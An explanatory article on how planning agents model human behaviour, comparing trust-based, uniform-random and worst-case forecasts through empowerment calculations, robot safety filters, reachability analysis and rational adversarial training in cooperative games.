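# Trust assumptions in human-agent planning: cooperative, random and worst-case models of the human

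## How an agent plans around a human

Robots, game characters and other artificial agents often act in the same places as people. The result of an agent's action then depends partly on what a person does next, so the agent needs a forecast of that person's behavior to plan. This forecast, called the agent's *human model*, assigns a probability to each action open to the human. The probabilities can come from watching the human, or a designer can fix them beforehand, for example by treating every action as equally likely or by assuming the worst. A designer can also build in a *trust assumption*, which excludes from the forecast any action by which the human would destroy the agent's own ability to act.

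This form of the idea comes from video games. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a computer-controlled companion for a small dungeon-crawler, a game in which the player moves through rooms and corridors towards a goal while enemies attack. The player, companion and enemies take turns to step, shoot or idle, and a shot hits whoever is within range in the direction the shooter faces, including allies. The companion has to stay close enough to the player to help, but this also puts it where the player can kill it. Under the first version of the program, the companion might "flee", preferring to stay out of the player's shooting range.

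The companion retreated without being programmed to fear the player. This behavior followed from a measure of how much the companion could still do, combined with a forecast in which the player was as likely to shoot it as to take any other action.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure, called *empowerment*, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a guide for agents that have no particular task. They had noticed that money, rank in a group of chimpanzees and the number of available moves in the board game Othello are all worth having because they leave more options open. They wanted one quantity to cover such cases, computed only from what an agent can do and what it can perceive. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a version of it to language-model assistants, which learn to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design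 decisions to the programmer.

At each time step, the agent receives a sensor reading and takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, which produces the next sensor reading, and the loop repeats. In a turn-based game, the human player's move is also part of this loop. The agent, here the player's companion, acts at time t, the player acts at t+1, and the companion's reading at t+2 reflects both moves.

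Empowerment treats the stretch from action to later reading as a communication channel, in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory. The agent "sends" by choosing an action and "receives" through its own sensor some steps later. If the reading reveals which action the agent took, the channel carries a lot of information. If the reading would have been the same whatever the agent did, it carries none. The standard quantity here is the mutual information between the reading S and the action A:

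I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the reading, −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which measures in bits how uncertain the reading is in advance. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the action. The difference between them is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each action, and an agent that always does the same thing sends nothing, however capable it is. Empowerment is about capability, so it takes the maximum over every possible way of picking actions. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. For an agent in state r:

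Emp(r) = max over p(a) of I(S; A | r)

The distribution p(a) in this formula is used only to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff, which may value the option of jumping and still never jump. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) likewise says that when empowerment is computed for a human, the maximising distribution is not a model of what the human will do. It also stresses that the formula contains no goal, so a state can score highly for influence that is useless to whoever has it.

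In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart, so two actions with the same result count once. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the derivation. Knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the reading, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains to maximise. Entropy is greatest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, and for N equally likely readings it equals log₂ N.

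Klyubin and colleagues' first example was an agent on an endless square grid that can step in four directions or stay put. After one step it can be in 5 cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but these end in only 13 cells, or 3.70 bits. If the grid contains a box the agent can push, its five-step empowerment rises from 5.93 bits in the open to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it can also determine where the box ends up. If the agent's sensor doesn't register the box, empowerment is the same everywhere on the grid.

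When results are partly random, H(S | A) is above zero and empowerment falls below the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. It reaches zero when the agent's actions make no difference to what it perceives. For example, Klyubin and colleagues suggested treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect. That leaves one possible outcome, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. A designer who uses empowerment therefore needs no separate penalty for dying. A robot that is switched off also has zero empowerment, for the same reason.

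The designer must still choose the *lookahead*, the number of steps n over which the agent computes empowerment. In the formula, A then stands for a sequence of n actions and S for the reading after the last one. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain in *Keep Your Options Open* that empowerment reflects only those features of the world that the agent's actions can reach within that horizon. The dungeon companion had a lookahead of 2. A character with plenty of health loses no abilities when a bullet hits it, so at a short lookahead the injury left its empowerment unchanged. As a result, the companion protected the player only when the player's health was lower than the lookahead. Guckelsberger and colleagues solved this by making a character's actions fail more often as its health dropped. A longer lookahead would also have worked but required more computation, since five actions give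 25 sequences of length two and 3,125 of length five.

### Where the human model enters

Empowerment scores states, and an agent has to choose actions. The usual rule, which Salge and Polani describe, is to work out which states each action could lead to and take the action with the highest average empowerment afterwards. If a human moves before the agent's next turn, the state that follows depends on the human's action too. The average is then the agent's *expected empowerment*:

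Expected empowerment of a = Σ over h of p(h) × Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a, h) × Emp(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, h runs over the human's possible responses, and s′ is a state that can result. The calculation goes in this order:

1. Take one of the agent's available actions.
2. List the human's possible responses and give each a probability p(h).
3. For each response, use the rules of the world to find the states that could follow.
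4. Compute the agent's empowerment in each of those states.
5. Multiply each value by the probability of reaching that state, and add up.

After doing this for every action, the agent takes the action with the largest total. The human model is p(h) in the second step, and it may depend on the situation, including what the agent has just done. Everything else describes the world, the agent's body or the measure itself, so two agents with identical bodies in identical rooms can do opposite things if their values of p(h) differ.

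*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018), a follow-up about hostile characters, gives the clearest account of the timing. The character weighs both the player's empowerment and its own. It evaluates the player's empowerment at t+1, just before the player moves, and its own at t+2, which requires predicting the player's move. An error in that prediction therefore directly affects the character's estimate of its own future empowerment.

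When the agent looks several steps ahead, the human also acts during the steps over which the agent computes empowerment, and those actions become part of the channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work through the reverse case, in which a human's empowerment depends on a robot. They average the robot's action into the probabilities that link the human's actions to later states. Averaging inside the channel can give a very different answer from averaging afterwards. Suppose an agent has a switch that turns a lamp on or off, and a human swaps the wires half of the time. If the human acts first and the agent can see the wiring, the agent controls the lamp either way and has 1 bit of empowerment. If the human acts after the agent has set the switch, the lamp comes on half of the time whatever the agent chose, and the agent has 0 bits. The human's unpredictability is enough to lower the agent's empowerment,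 even though the human in this example means no harm and does none.

In the 2016 companion, the trust assumption affects only how the program averages over states, after it has computed empowerment in each one. Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote that coordination would have to extend to the calculation of empowerment itself.

Salge and Polani tested how much the human model alone affects a robot's empowerment, using a simulated robot with a safety mechanism that turns it off whenever it comes too close to a person. They computed the robot's empowerment for every position in a room, then repeated the calculation, changing only the assumed distribution of the human's movements over the next three steps. With the more accurate forecast, in which the human walks towards the upper left, the zone of zero empowerment shifted, and its edge became sharper because the human added less noise. They expect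 that a robot could keep more of its empowerment close to a reliably predictable human if it stayed on the side the human was walking away from. The test used a single invented room and the robot did not actually move through it, so the size of the effect means little, though its direction is what one would expect from the formula.

Planning agents still commonly use human models of this kind. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the robot uses a policy that the designer must supply. This policy assigns probabilities to human actions for each state and each goal a person might be pursuing, but the robot holds no beliefs about which goals people actually have.

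### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a companion can stay beside the player or move out of range. Beside the player, it can bring about 5 distinguishable outcomes, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Out of range, it has its back to a wall and can bring about only 4, or 2 bits. Four of the player's five actions leave the companion's options unchanged. The fifth is a shot, which kills the companion if it is beside the player, leaving it with 0 bits, but cannot reach it if it has moved away.

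Leaving is worth 2 bits whatever the player does. The value of staying depends on the human model:

| Human model | Probability of a shot | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action equally likely (uniform-random) | 1/5 | 4/5 × 2.32 = 1.86 bits | 2 bits | Leave |
| The worst action for the agent (worst-case) | 1 | 0 bits | 2 bits | Leave |
| No action that destroys the agent's empowerment (trust) | 0 | 2.32 bits | 2 bits | Stay |

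Only the trusting companion stays, because it has a different number in one column. It has no better information about the player than the other two, and it doesn't value company more.

The table also contains a threshold. Write q for the probability of a shot. Staying and leaving are equally good when

(1 − q) × 2.32 = 2

which gives q = 1 − 2/2.32, or about 0.14. Below that probability the companion does better to stay, and above it to leave. The uniform-random model puts the shot at 0.20, on the wrong side of the line for anyone who wants a companion that stays. A companion that learned the probability from the player's behaviour would stay or go depending on which side of 0.14 its estimate fell.

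The threshold is low because, compared with leaving, the companion gains only 0.32 bits by staying if the player doesn't shoot, but loses 2 bits if the player does. The break-even probability is one minus the ratio of the empowerment elsewhere to the empowerment beside the player, so it depends on the room's layout. With only 3 outcomes available elsewhere (1.58 bits), it rises to about 0.32, and the uniform-random companion stays as well. With 6 outcomes elsewhere (2.58 bits), even the trusting companion leaves, because it has more empowerment there than beside a player who never shoots.

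The example makes two important simplifications. First, it counts only the companion's own empowerment. The 2016 companion chose actions using a weighted sum of its own empowerment (weight 0.2), the player's empowerment (0.5) and the companion's influence on what the player perceives (0.3). The last two terms can keep the companion near the player when its own empowerment alone would favor moving away. Second, the example covers only one turn. If the player shot with probability 0.14 on every turn, a companion that kept accepting the risk would have about a 22% chance of surviving ten turns. A rule that compares only the next states does not account for this accumulated risk.

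### Trust in the human and trust in the agent

Most research on trust between people and machines is about whether the person trusts the machine and whether that trust is deserved. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) notes this focus on the human's trust and gives an example that shows why the robot's trust in the human also matters. A person positions the battery of an electric car, and a robot loosens its screws. If the person relies on the robot too much, they may leave it to deal with rusty screws it cannot handle. But the person can also put the battery down the wrong way round, and the robot may then drive its screwdriver into the battery's modules. A robot that trusted the person unconditionally would not check the placement, while one with no trust would check every placement and slow the work down.

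*Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi et al., 2019) found little work on robots' trust in humans, although a person can fail at a joint task just as a robot can. *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu et al., 2025) calls a human's trust "natural trust" and an artificial agent's trust "artificial trust". The trust assumption an agent makes about a human when planning falls under artificial trust.

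A human's trust in an agent can differ from the agent's trust in the human, and sometimes the two should move in opposite directions. Alhaji and colleagues point out that a person who trusts a robot highly may become careless around it, in which case the robot ought to trust that person less. The worked example does not depend on what the player thinks of the companion.

In planning, trusting a human means, in a narrow technical sense, putting little or no probability on certain human actions. Whether "trust" is the right word for this is open to dispute. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) draws on the social sciences to argue that trust is by definition a reciprocal commitment, and that even talk of a human's trust in a robot relies on an impoverished version of the concept. The objection is fair for human relationships, but the technical sense used in planning doesn't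 require reciprocity.

That meaning is also narrower than artificial trust as Centeio Jorge and colleagues use it. In their search-and-rescue simulation, the agent starts from a neutral score and adjusts it as the human works, with separate beliefs about whether the person can do a task and whether they will. The 2016 companion makes no such assessment and cannot distinguish a player who would never shoot an ally from one who might do so by mistake. In a later account of the companion, Salge and Polani note that without trust a robot has to guard against negligent humans as well as malevolent ones. An agent that assumes the human will not destroy it guards against neither, so it relies on the player's aim as much as on the player's intentions.

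## Treating every human action as equally likely

The simplest human model gives every action open to the human the same probability, 1/n for n actions. A designer can build this *uniform-random model* from a list of the available actions, without observing anyone. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted this in 2016 because they were writing a companion for games in which a program generates the levels, and perhaps one day the rules. Earlier companions needed long training or a fixed statement of the player's goal, and either could become useless when the game changed. A program that weights all actions equally can recalculate from the new list of actions.

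The uniform-random model is also the limiting case of a more common one. Many robots use the Boltzmann model, in which people tend to choose actions that are good for them but sometimes choose worse ones:

p(h) ∝ exp(β × value of h to the human)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that raising β from zero to infinity takes the model from completely random choice to perfect choice. At zero, the values of the actions no longer affect the choice, so the designer needn't claim to know anything about the human's goals.

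Equal weighting also gives every action a nonzero probability, which helps if the agent is going to learn about the human later. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, points out that standard probabilistic updating can never raise a probability that starts at zero. With a uniform forecast, evidence can change the probability of any action.

### The listing problem

The usual argument for equal probabilities is that an agent with no reason to expect one action more than another should expect them all equally. John Maynard Keynes named this the *principle of indifference* in 1921, and immediately warned that it can lead to contradictions. In one of his examples, which Norton retells, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, but we don't know which. The principle gives France a probability of 1/3. If we list the options as France and the British Isles instead, it gives France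 1/2, although we have learned nothing new about the man.

The probability of each player action also depends on how the designer lists the actions. In the 2016 dungeon, the player can move in four directions, shoot or idle. If each direction is listed separately, a shot has a probability of 1/6. If the designer lists "move" once, the probability is 1/3.

Adding actions to the model can change what the agent does. In the earlier worked example, the companion stayed beside the player if the probability of a shot was below about 0.14, and left when five equally likely actions put it at 0.20. Suppose a new version of the game also lets the player eat, read a map and wave. With eight actions, the assumed probability of a shot falls to 0.125, so the companion stays, even though the player is no less likely to shoot than before.

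The list of actions matters because their consequences differ so much. If every action left the companion with the same empowerment, any set of weights would give the same average. The problem is worst when one action is fatal and the rest are harmless, which is the situation Guckelsberger and colleagues wrote their trust assumption for.

Dividing the list of actions as finely as possible does not by itself make them equally likely. The method works for two coin tosses, where splitting "one head" into head-tail and tail-head gives four equally likely outcomes. A turn-based game also supplies such a list, since the player has only so many buttons. But Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, observes that the four outcomes are equally likely only because someone tossed the coins fairly. If the two coins are in a collector's display, one head and one tail may be nearly certain, because the collector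 wants to show both sides. A player's choice of button is more like the display than the toss, since the player also chooses for a reason.

There may be no finest list of actions for a person near a robot, because people move continuously. Norton gives the example of color, where equal probabilities for equal ranges of wavelength give unequal probabilities for equal ranges of frequency. The same problem arises with walking speed and arrival time. Suppose a person two metres from a robot may approach at anything from 0.5 to 2 metres per second, and so will arrive in 1 to 4 seconds. The chance of arrival within two seconds is 2/3 if all speeds are equally likely, but 1/3 if all arrival times are equally likely. The designer has to choose one of these assumptions, and not knowing the person's intentions gives no reason to prefer either.

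Norton concludes that assigning equal probabilities already requires knowing which division of the possibilities is the right one. On this view, a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant would believe "one head" to the same degree as each of the two ways of getting one head, but the probability of "one head" has to be the sum of the probabilities of those two ways. I find no fault in this as an account of ignorance, but it doesn't much help a planner that computes a weighted average and needs weights that sum to one.

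A designer can instead judge which level of detail suits the problem, an approach that Norton finds in the work of the statisticians Kass and Wasserman. This is sensible, but the forecast then depends on the designer's judgement about people, which the uniform-random model was supposed to make unnecessary. Equal weighting also ignores what the companion knows about the player's actions. To compute its expected empowerment, the companion must work out what each action would do, and a player who shoots the companion loses a helper.

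People's choices also depend less on which options are listed than equal weighting implies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked people online to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left-hand path and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model treats each path as a separate option, so it predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. A model that gives less weight to paths resembling one another predicted 47.5%, which was not significantly different from the observed figure. The second group made only 37 choices, so the size of the Boltzmann model's error is uncertain, but its prediction was clearly too low.

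The same correction could make the companion more timid, because counting the four moves as near-duplicates would raise the probability of a shot from 1/6 towards 1/3.

### Why unpredictability lowers empowerment

So far the danger has come from a player who can kill. Equal weighting can also make an agent avoid a human who can't hurt it, because an unpredictable human makes the results of the agent's own actions less certain.

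Noise raises H(S | A), the remaining uncertainty that the empowerment formula subtracts. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this term as favoring actions with predictable outcomes. In the lamp example from the first section, if the human swaps the wires with probability q after the agent sets the switch, the term equals H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), and the agent's empowerment is 1 − H(q) bits.

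| How often the human swaps the wires | Agent's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| 25% of the time | 0.19 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0 bits |
| Always | 1 bit |

A human who always swaps the wires doesn't hinder the agent, since it can set the switch the other way. Under the uniform-random model, q is 50%, the worst value in the table, whatever the human actually does. More generally, Salge and Polani point out that uncertainty reduces an agent's empowerment in the same way whether it comes from the world or from errors in the agent's model.

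These calculations can exaggerate how much control the agent loses. Salge and Polani note that the usual method fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the agent cannot respond to what the human does partway through. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that lets each action depend on everything observed so far. An agent that can adjust to what it observes may keep some of the control it would lose with a fixed sequence.

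### Avoiding an agent that does no harm

Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), tested whether noise alone would make an agent keep its distance. Their fast method for estimating empowerment had assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, so they changed it to let noise vary from place to place, as it must if the source is another agent moving around.

The simulated world was a flat plane with two disc-shaped agents, each 0.3 metres across. At every step an agent turned by up to 45 degrees and accelerated. If the two met, they bounced apart without damage. The first agent started from various positions heading north-east, and the second started at a fixed point heading south-west. The second agent came in three versions:

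- an unpredictable one, which chose its turns uniformly at random
- a predictable one, which moved in a straight line, as the first agent's model correctly assumed
- an immovable one, which acted as a fixed obstacle

For each starting position, the researchers simulated each of the 625 possible four-turn sequences ten times, with five possible turns at each step. They recorded the first agent's final position and velocity. From these 6,250 runs they estimated how strongly the turns determined the result, treating the remaining variation as noise. Repeating a sequence gave different results only when the second agent was unpredictable.

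The first agent's empowerment was constant where the two agents could not meet. Where a collision was possible but not certain, empowerment dropped substantially if the second agent was unpredictable, and much less if that agent was predictable or immovable. Empowerment was higher in some positions where the agents already overlapped, because the simulated bounce gave the first agent extra speed that it could partly steer. This gain was smaller when the second agent was unpredictable.

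The first agent was then allowed to move. At each step it compared five turns and took the one that led to the state with the highest four-step empowerment. Only three of its paths ended in a collision with the random agent, while most ended in a collision with the agent that moved straight ahead. The first agent had no rule to avoid anything, and collisions did not damage it.

This is good evidence that unpredictability alone can produce avoidance, at least in a world this simple. But this approach would be a poor way to build a robot that must never bump into people. As Salge and colleagues acknowledge, an explicit avoidance algorithm would work better, and their agent would have avoided every collision if collisions had broken its motors.

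The experiment also can't separate the effect of the other agent's behaviour from the effect of the first agent's forecast, because the forecast was always right about the other agent's type. When the other agent acted randomly, the first agent also expected it to act randomly.

### Changing only the forecast

Salge and Polani's 2017 simulation was based on a physical robot that Leu and colleagues had built to follow a person around a room. The robot used a map of its own empowerment to avoid walls and narrow passages, but its model left out the person's behaviour. When the simulation added that behaviour and a safety shutdown, the robot's empowerment near the person fell drastically.

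Salge and Polani used 2,000 random trajectories to represent where the person might go. A more accurate forecast alone moved the zone of zero empowerment and sharpened its edge, as described in the first section.

Just outside the shutdown distance, some of the person's possible paths would stop the robot and others would leave it free, so the same action can leave the robot in different places. A vague forecast of the person's path spreads this uncertainty over a wider band of positions than a narrow forecast, which leaves more positions clearly safe or clearly unsafe. A robot using the vague forecast would therefore have reason to avoid places where it could have worked.

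An agent that begins with a uniform-random model might also never find this out, because the model can keep it away from the people whose behaviour would correct it. Salge and colleagues suggested in 2013 that spending time with an unpredictable agent could be useful later if it taught the first agent to predict the other's behaviour. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead does not account for this benefit. Salge and Polani also expected that agents still learning their models might at first be averse to meeting others, and proposed something like the socialization of young animals.

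More recent work still treats other agents as a source of interference but no longer assumes that their actions are uniformly random. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, compute each agent's empowerment by assuming that the others use the distribution of actions that maximises their own empowerment. This also needs no data on past behaviour, but it does need a model of how the agents affect one another. Then, when an agent chooses its next move, the program assumes that all the others do nothing, so a single decision can involve two different models of them.

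### A hostile character with a neutral forecast

In 2018 Guckelsberger and colleagues used the uniform-random model for a character meant to make the game harder for the player. The character was in a similar dungeon, with lava and healing stations added. By default, it scored actions with weights of 0.5 on its own expected empowerment, 0.1 on its influence on what the player perceives, and −0.5 on the player's expected empowerment, which made it hostile.

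Once the character could push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal others, it kept the dying player alive but too weak to reach safety, because a living player it could control added to its own empowerment and a weak one had little empowerment left. With less weight on its own empowerment, it let the player die.

The program treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, so it assumed neither that the player would fight back nor that the player would try to survive. This produced a strange error when the character could fly and the player could only attack at close range on the ground. The character escaped over the lava, and the program predicted that the player was as likely to follow it there as to stay on the platform. Yet following would have reduced the player's health and therefore the player's empowerment, which was the character's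 goal.

The character still coped with many threats, because equal weighting gave each one some probability. When the player gained a ranged attack, the character dodged and kept its distance. Because the researchers controlled the player, these demonstrations don't show how well the forecast would work against ordinary players.

These examples show that an agent's attitude to a human (the weight it puts on the human's empowerment) is a separate choice from its model of that human (the set of probabilities p(h)). The 2016 companion had a positive weight but still fled from the player until its designers changed the forecast. The 2018 character had a negative weight and the same kind of forecast that had made the companion flee. An agent's distance from people is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it is well disposed towards them.

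The two choices can still fit together badly. A player who has just been pushed into lava is unlikely to act at random, so Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a better forecast. They rejected a model in which the player always tries to minimise the character's empowerment, because people with a goal to reach may prefer to evade an enemy rather than attack it. They instead suggested modelling the player as someone who maximises their own empowerment. This model would still require no data from past games, and it would predict that the player is unlikely to walk into the lava.

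## Planning for the worst the human could do

The uniform-random model gives a fatal action the same weight as a harmless one. The *worst-case model* gives it all the weight. For each of its own actions, the agent finds the human response that would leave it worst off, then takes the action whose worst outcome is best. Decision theorists call this the *maximin* rule:

chosen action = the a that maximises [ min over h of u(a, h) ]

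Here u(a, h) is the value to the agent of taking action a when the human responds with h. In the earlier worked example, this rule makes the companion leave the player.

In return, a companion that leaves is guaranteed at least 2 bits afterwards whatever the player does, and the designer doesn't have to defend any particular set of probabilities. The rule also avoids the listing problem, because splitting one action into several doesn't change the worst outcome. The choice between walking speeds and arrival times doesn't matter either, since the fastest approach is also the earliest arrival.

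The guaranteed minimum holds only if the list of human actions is complete and the agent's model of the physics is right. The guarantee can fail if the list omits a harmful action, though extra harmless actions don't affect it.

### Physical safety

Worst-case planning is most justified when a machine could injure someone. Industrial robots that work near people often follow a rule called speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to stay far enough from a person to stop before the two could touch (*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, 2025). The required distance depends on the person's speed towards the robot, the robot's reaction time and braking, and the uncertainty of its sensors.

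Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 0.6 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 0.96 metres and the robot 0.35. With 0.1 metres for sensor error, the robot has to begin its stop when they are 1.41 metres apart. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second instead, it needs only 0.77 metres.

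*Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes that such precautionary slowdowns significantly increase the time a robot takes to finish each job. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) trace some unnecessary stops to the assumption that people keep walking at a constant velocity. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will come while the robot brakes.

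*Reachability analysis* applies the same reasoning to machines that can steer as well as stop. It treats the human as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, that can do anything within fixed physical limits. The calculation starts from the states in which the human and the robot have collided and works backwards to find every state from which the human could move in a way that leads to a collision whatever the robot does. These states are unsafe. From any other state, the robot can always avoid a collision.

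Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, used this method for a full-size self-driving car. They computed a number V for each combination of the two cars' relative position, heading and speeds. V is the smallest gap that would eventually open up between the cars if the human did everything possible to cause a collision and the robot did everything possible to avoid one. Unsafe states are those where V is zero or less. The best evasive action is then

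u_R = the robot control that maximises [ min over u_H of ∇V(x) · f(x, u_R, u_H) ]

where x is the relative state, u_H is the human's control and f gives the rate at which x changes. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes, so this is the maximin rule applied at every instant.

Working backwards also keeps the robot from being more cautious than necessary. A simpler method computes everywhere the human could go and keeps the robot out of that region. The region grows with time, and in a crowd it can leave the robot with no path. As Leung and colleagues point out, this method leaves out the robot's ability to watch the human and react. The backward calculation includes those reactions, so the robot can safely come closer.

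Their car had to swap lanes with a car beside it. A planner with a probabilistic model of the human driver proposed a path about three times a second, and a controller followed it, updating 100 times a second. The controller added the worst-case constraint only when V came close to zero. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement a *safety filter*, which monitors the robot and changes its actions only when necessary. A robot with a filter can plan for ordinary human behaviour most of the time and for the worst case only near the edge of the safe region.

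In the main tests, a person drove a virtual second car with a joystick and sometimes swerved blindly towards the real one. In a separate simulation, Leung and colleagues compared the worst-case controller with one that expected the human's car to keep its speed and heading. When the human's car curved into the robot's lane, the robot with the fixed forecast hit it, while the robot with the worst-case controller got out of the way.

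The tests also showed how a guarantee can fail. V dropped below zero even with controllers meant to prevent this, because the calculation assumed the robot could change its steering instantly. The real car took about two seconds to steer from one extreme to the other. The calculation also assumed the human's car was more agile than a real car, so a human driver who stayed in lane, slightly towards the robot's side, could make the robot swerve. A wider safety margin would not have fixed this, because V could fall from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, and a margin above 0.5 would have kept the robot from changing lanes even beside a careful driver. A more detailed model would help, but this one already took about 70 hours to compute on a coarse grid.

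Standard reachability analysis also assumes that the robot knows exactly where everything is. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) drops this assumption by treating unexpected sensor readings as a second, bounded adversary. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the robot treated its estimates as exact. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the robot is safe only with a probability that the designer chooses.

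Planning for fewer possible human actions also gives the robot more freedom to move. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) presents a method that detects whether the human is leading or following and considers only the human controls consistent with that role. This enlarges the safe region, but the safety guarantee then depends on the robot identifying the role correctly.

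### When the partner can ruin everything

A robot can usually avoid a collision without the human's help, but it may need that help to finish a shared task. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) describes games in which the robot must reach a goal and stay safe while a "virtual adversary" in the human's place tries to stop it. If the human can block the goal, no plan can guarantee that the robot will reach it against this adversary.

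Suppose a robot and a person are carrying a sofa that fits through either of two doors. They score 1 if they head for the same door, 0 if they pull in different directions and −1 if the person drops the sofa.

| Robot's choice | Person goes left | Person goes right | Person drops the sofa | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Both choices have the same worst outcome, so the maximin rule ranks them equally. This remains true if the person is already walking left, because the person could still drop the sofa. If the floor were slightly harder on the left, the robot would go right, whichever way the person was heading. If the robot could refuse to carry the sofa for a guaranteed score of 0, it would refuse.

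The same problem arises in *reactive synthesis*, in which software generates a robot's strategy from a formal statement of its task. The aim is usually a "winning" strategy, which completes the task whatever the human does. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, give the example of a robot that has to move a box to a goal while a person can always intervene. No winning strategy exists, so existing methods result in the robot "giving up" on a task that most people would let it finish.

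Assuming that the person will eventually help may not be enough. In an example from *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026), a vacuum-cleaning robot has to keep visiting every room, and the designer assumes that every door will keep opening from time to time. An adversary can satisfy this assumption by opening each door while the robot is far away and closing it when the robot arrives.

Even when a winning strategy exists, it can make the robot a poor partner. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024) calls this behaviour "unfriendly" because the robot treats the person as a competitor. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists the adversarial human among the models in use, alongside collaborative and uncertain ones.

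Worst-case partners also cause problems in training. In chess or Go, a program improves by playing against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, explain why this *adversarial training* breaks down in cooperative games. The adversary can lower its partner's score most easily by refusing to do its own part, although this lowers its own score too. They call this *self-sabotage*. The partner learns nothing from it, because no change in the partner's behaviour would have raised the score.

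### Adversaries that need a reason

Lauffer and colleagues keep the adversary but require it to be rational. Its policy, or way of choosing actions, must be the best response to at least one possible partner policy. Dropping the sofa is never the best response, so the adversary can no longer choose it. Going right is the best response to a robot that goes right, so the adversary can still use it against a robot that always goes left. The robot can then learn to pick each door half of the time, which scores 0.5 on average whichever door the person prefers.

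Checking every policy against every possible partner would be impractical in a larger game. Lauffer and colleagues therefore give the adversary a training partner called a *manipulator*. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator steers that learning so that the adversary will do badly with the agent under test. To do this, the manipulator calculates how a change in its behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning step. The researchers discard the manipulator after training, and they call the method *rational policy gradient*.

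One test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make soup in a small kitchen. An agent trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy, but only 4.6 with an adversary found by the new method. The agent played as if both cooks would circle the kitchen clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise. This is a real weakness in the agent, since an anticlockwise cook could work well with a different partner.

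The method can also expose sabotage that looks like a difference in style. Two earlier algorithms, designed to produce varied partners, trained cooks that scored 220 to 240 with their usual partners and about 1 or 2 with others. The cooks scored so low because they stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with a stranger, though the scores looked like evidence of incompatible ways of cooking. When Lauffer and colleagues added the rationality requirement to one of these algorithms, its cooks scored 240 with both kinds of partner.

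Another test put agents in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour, without seeing each other's position. The table gives average scores against three kinds of adversary. One can do anything, one is rational and tries to minimise the agent's score, and one is rational and looks for behaviour that another agent could handle but this one can't.

| How the agent was trained | Unrestricted adversary | Rational, minimises score | Rational, seeks avoidable failures |
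|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with rational adversaries | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

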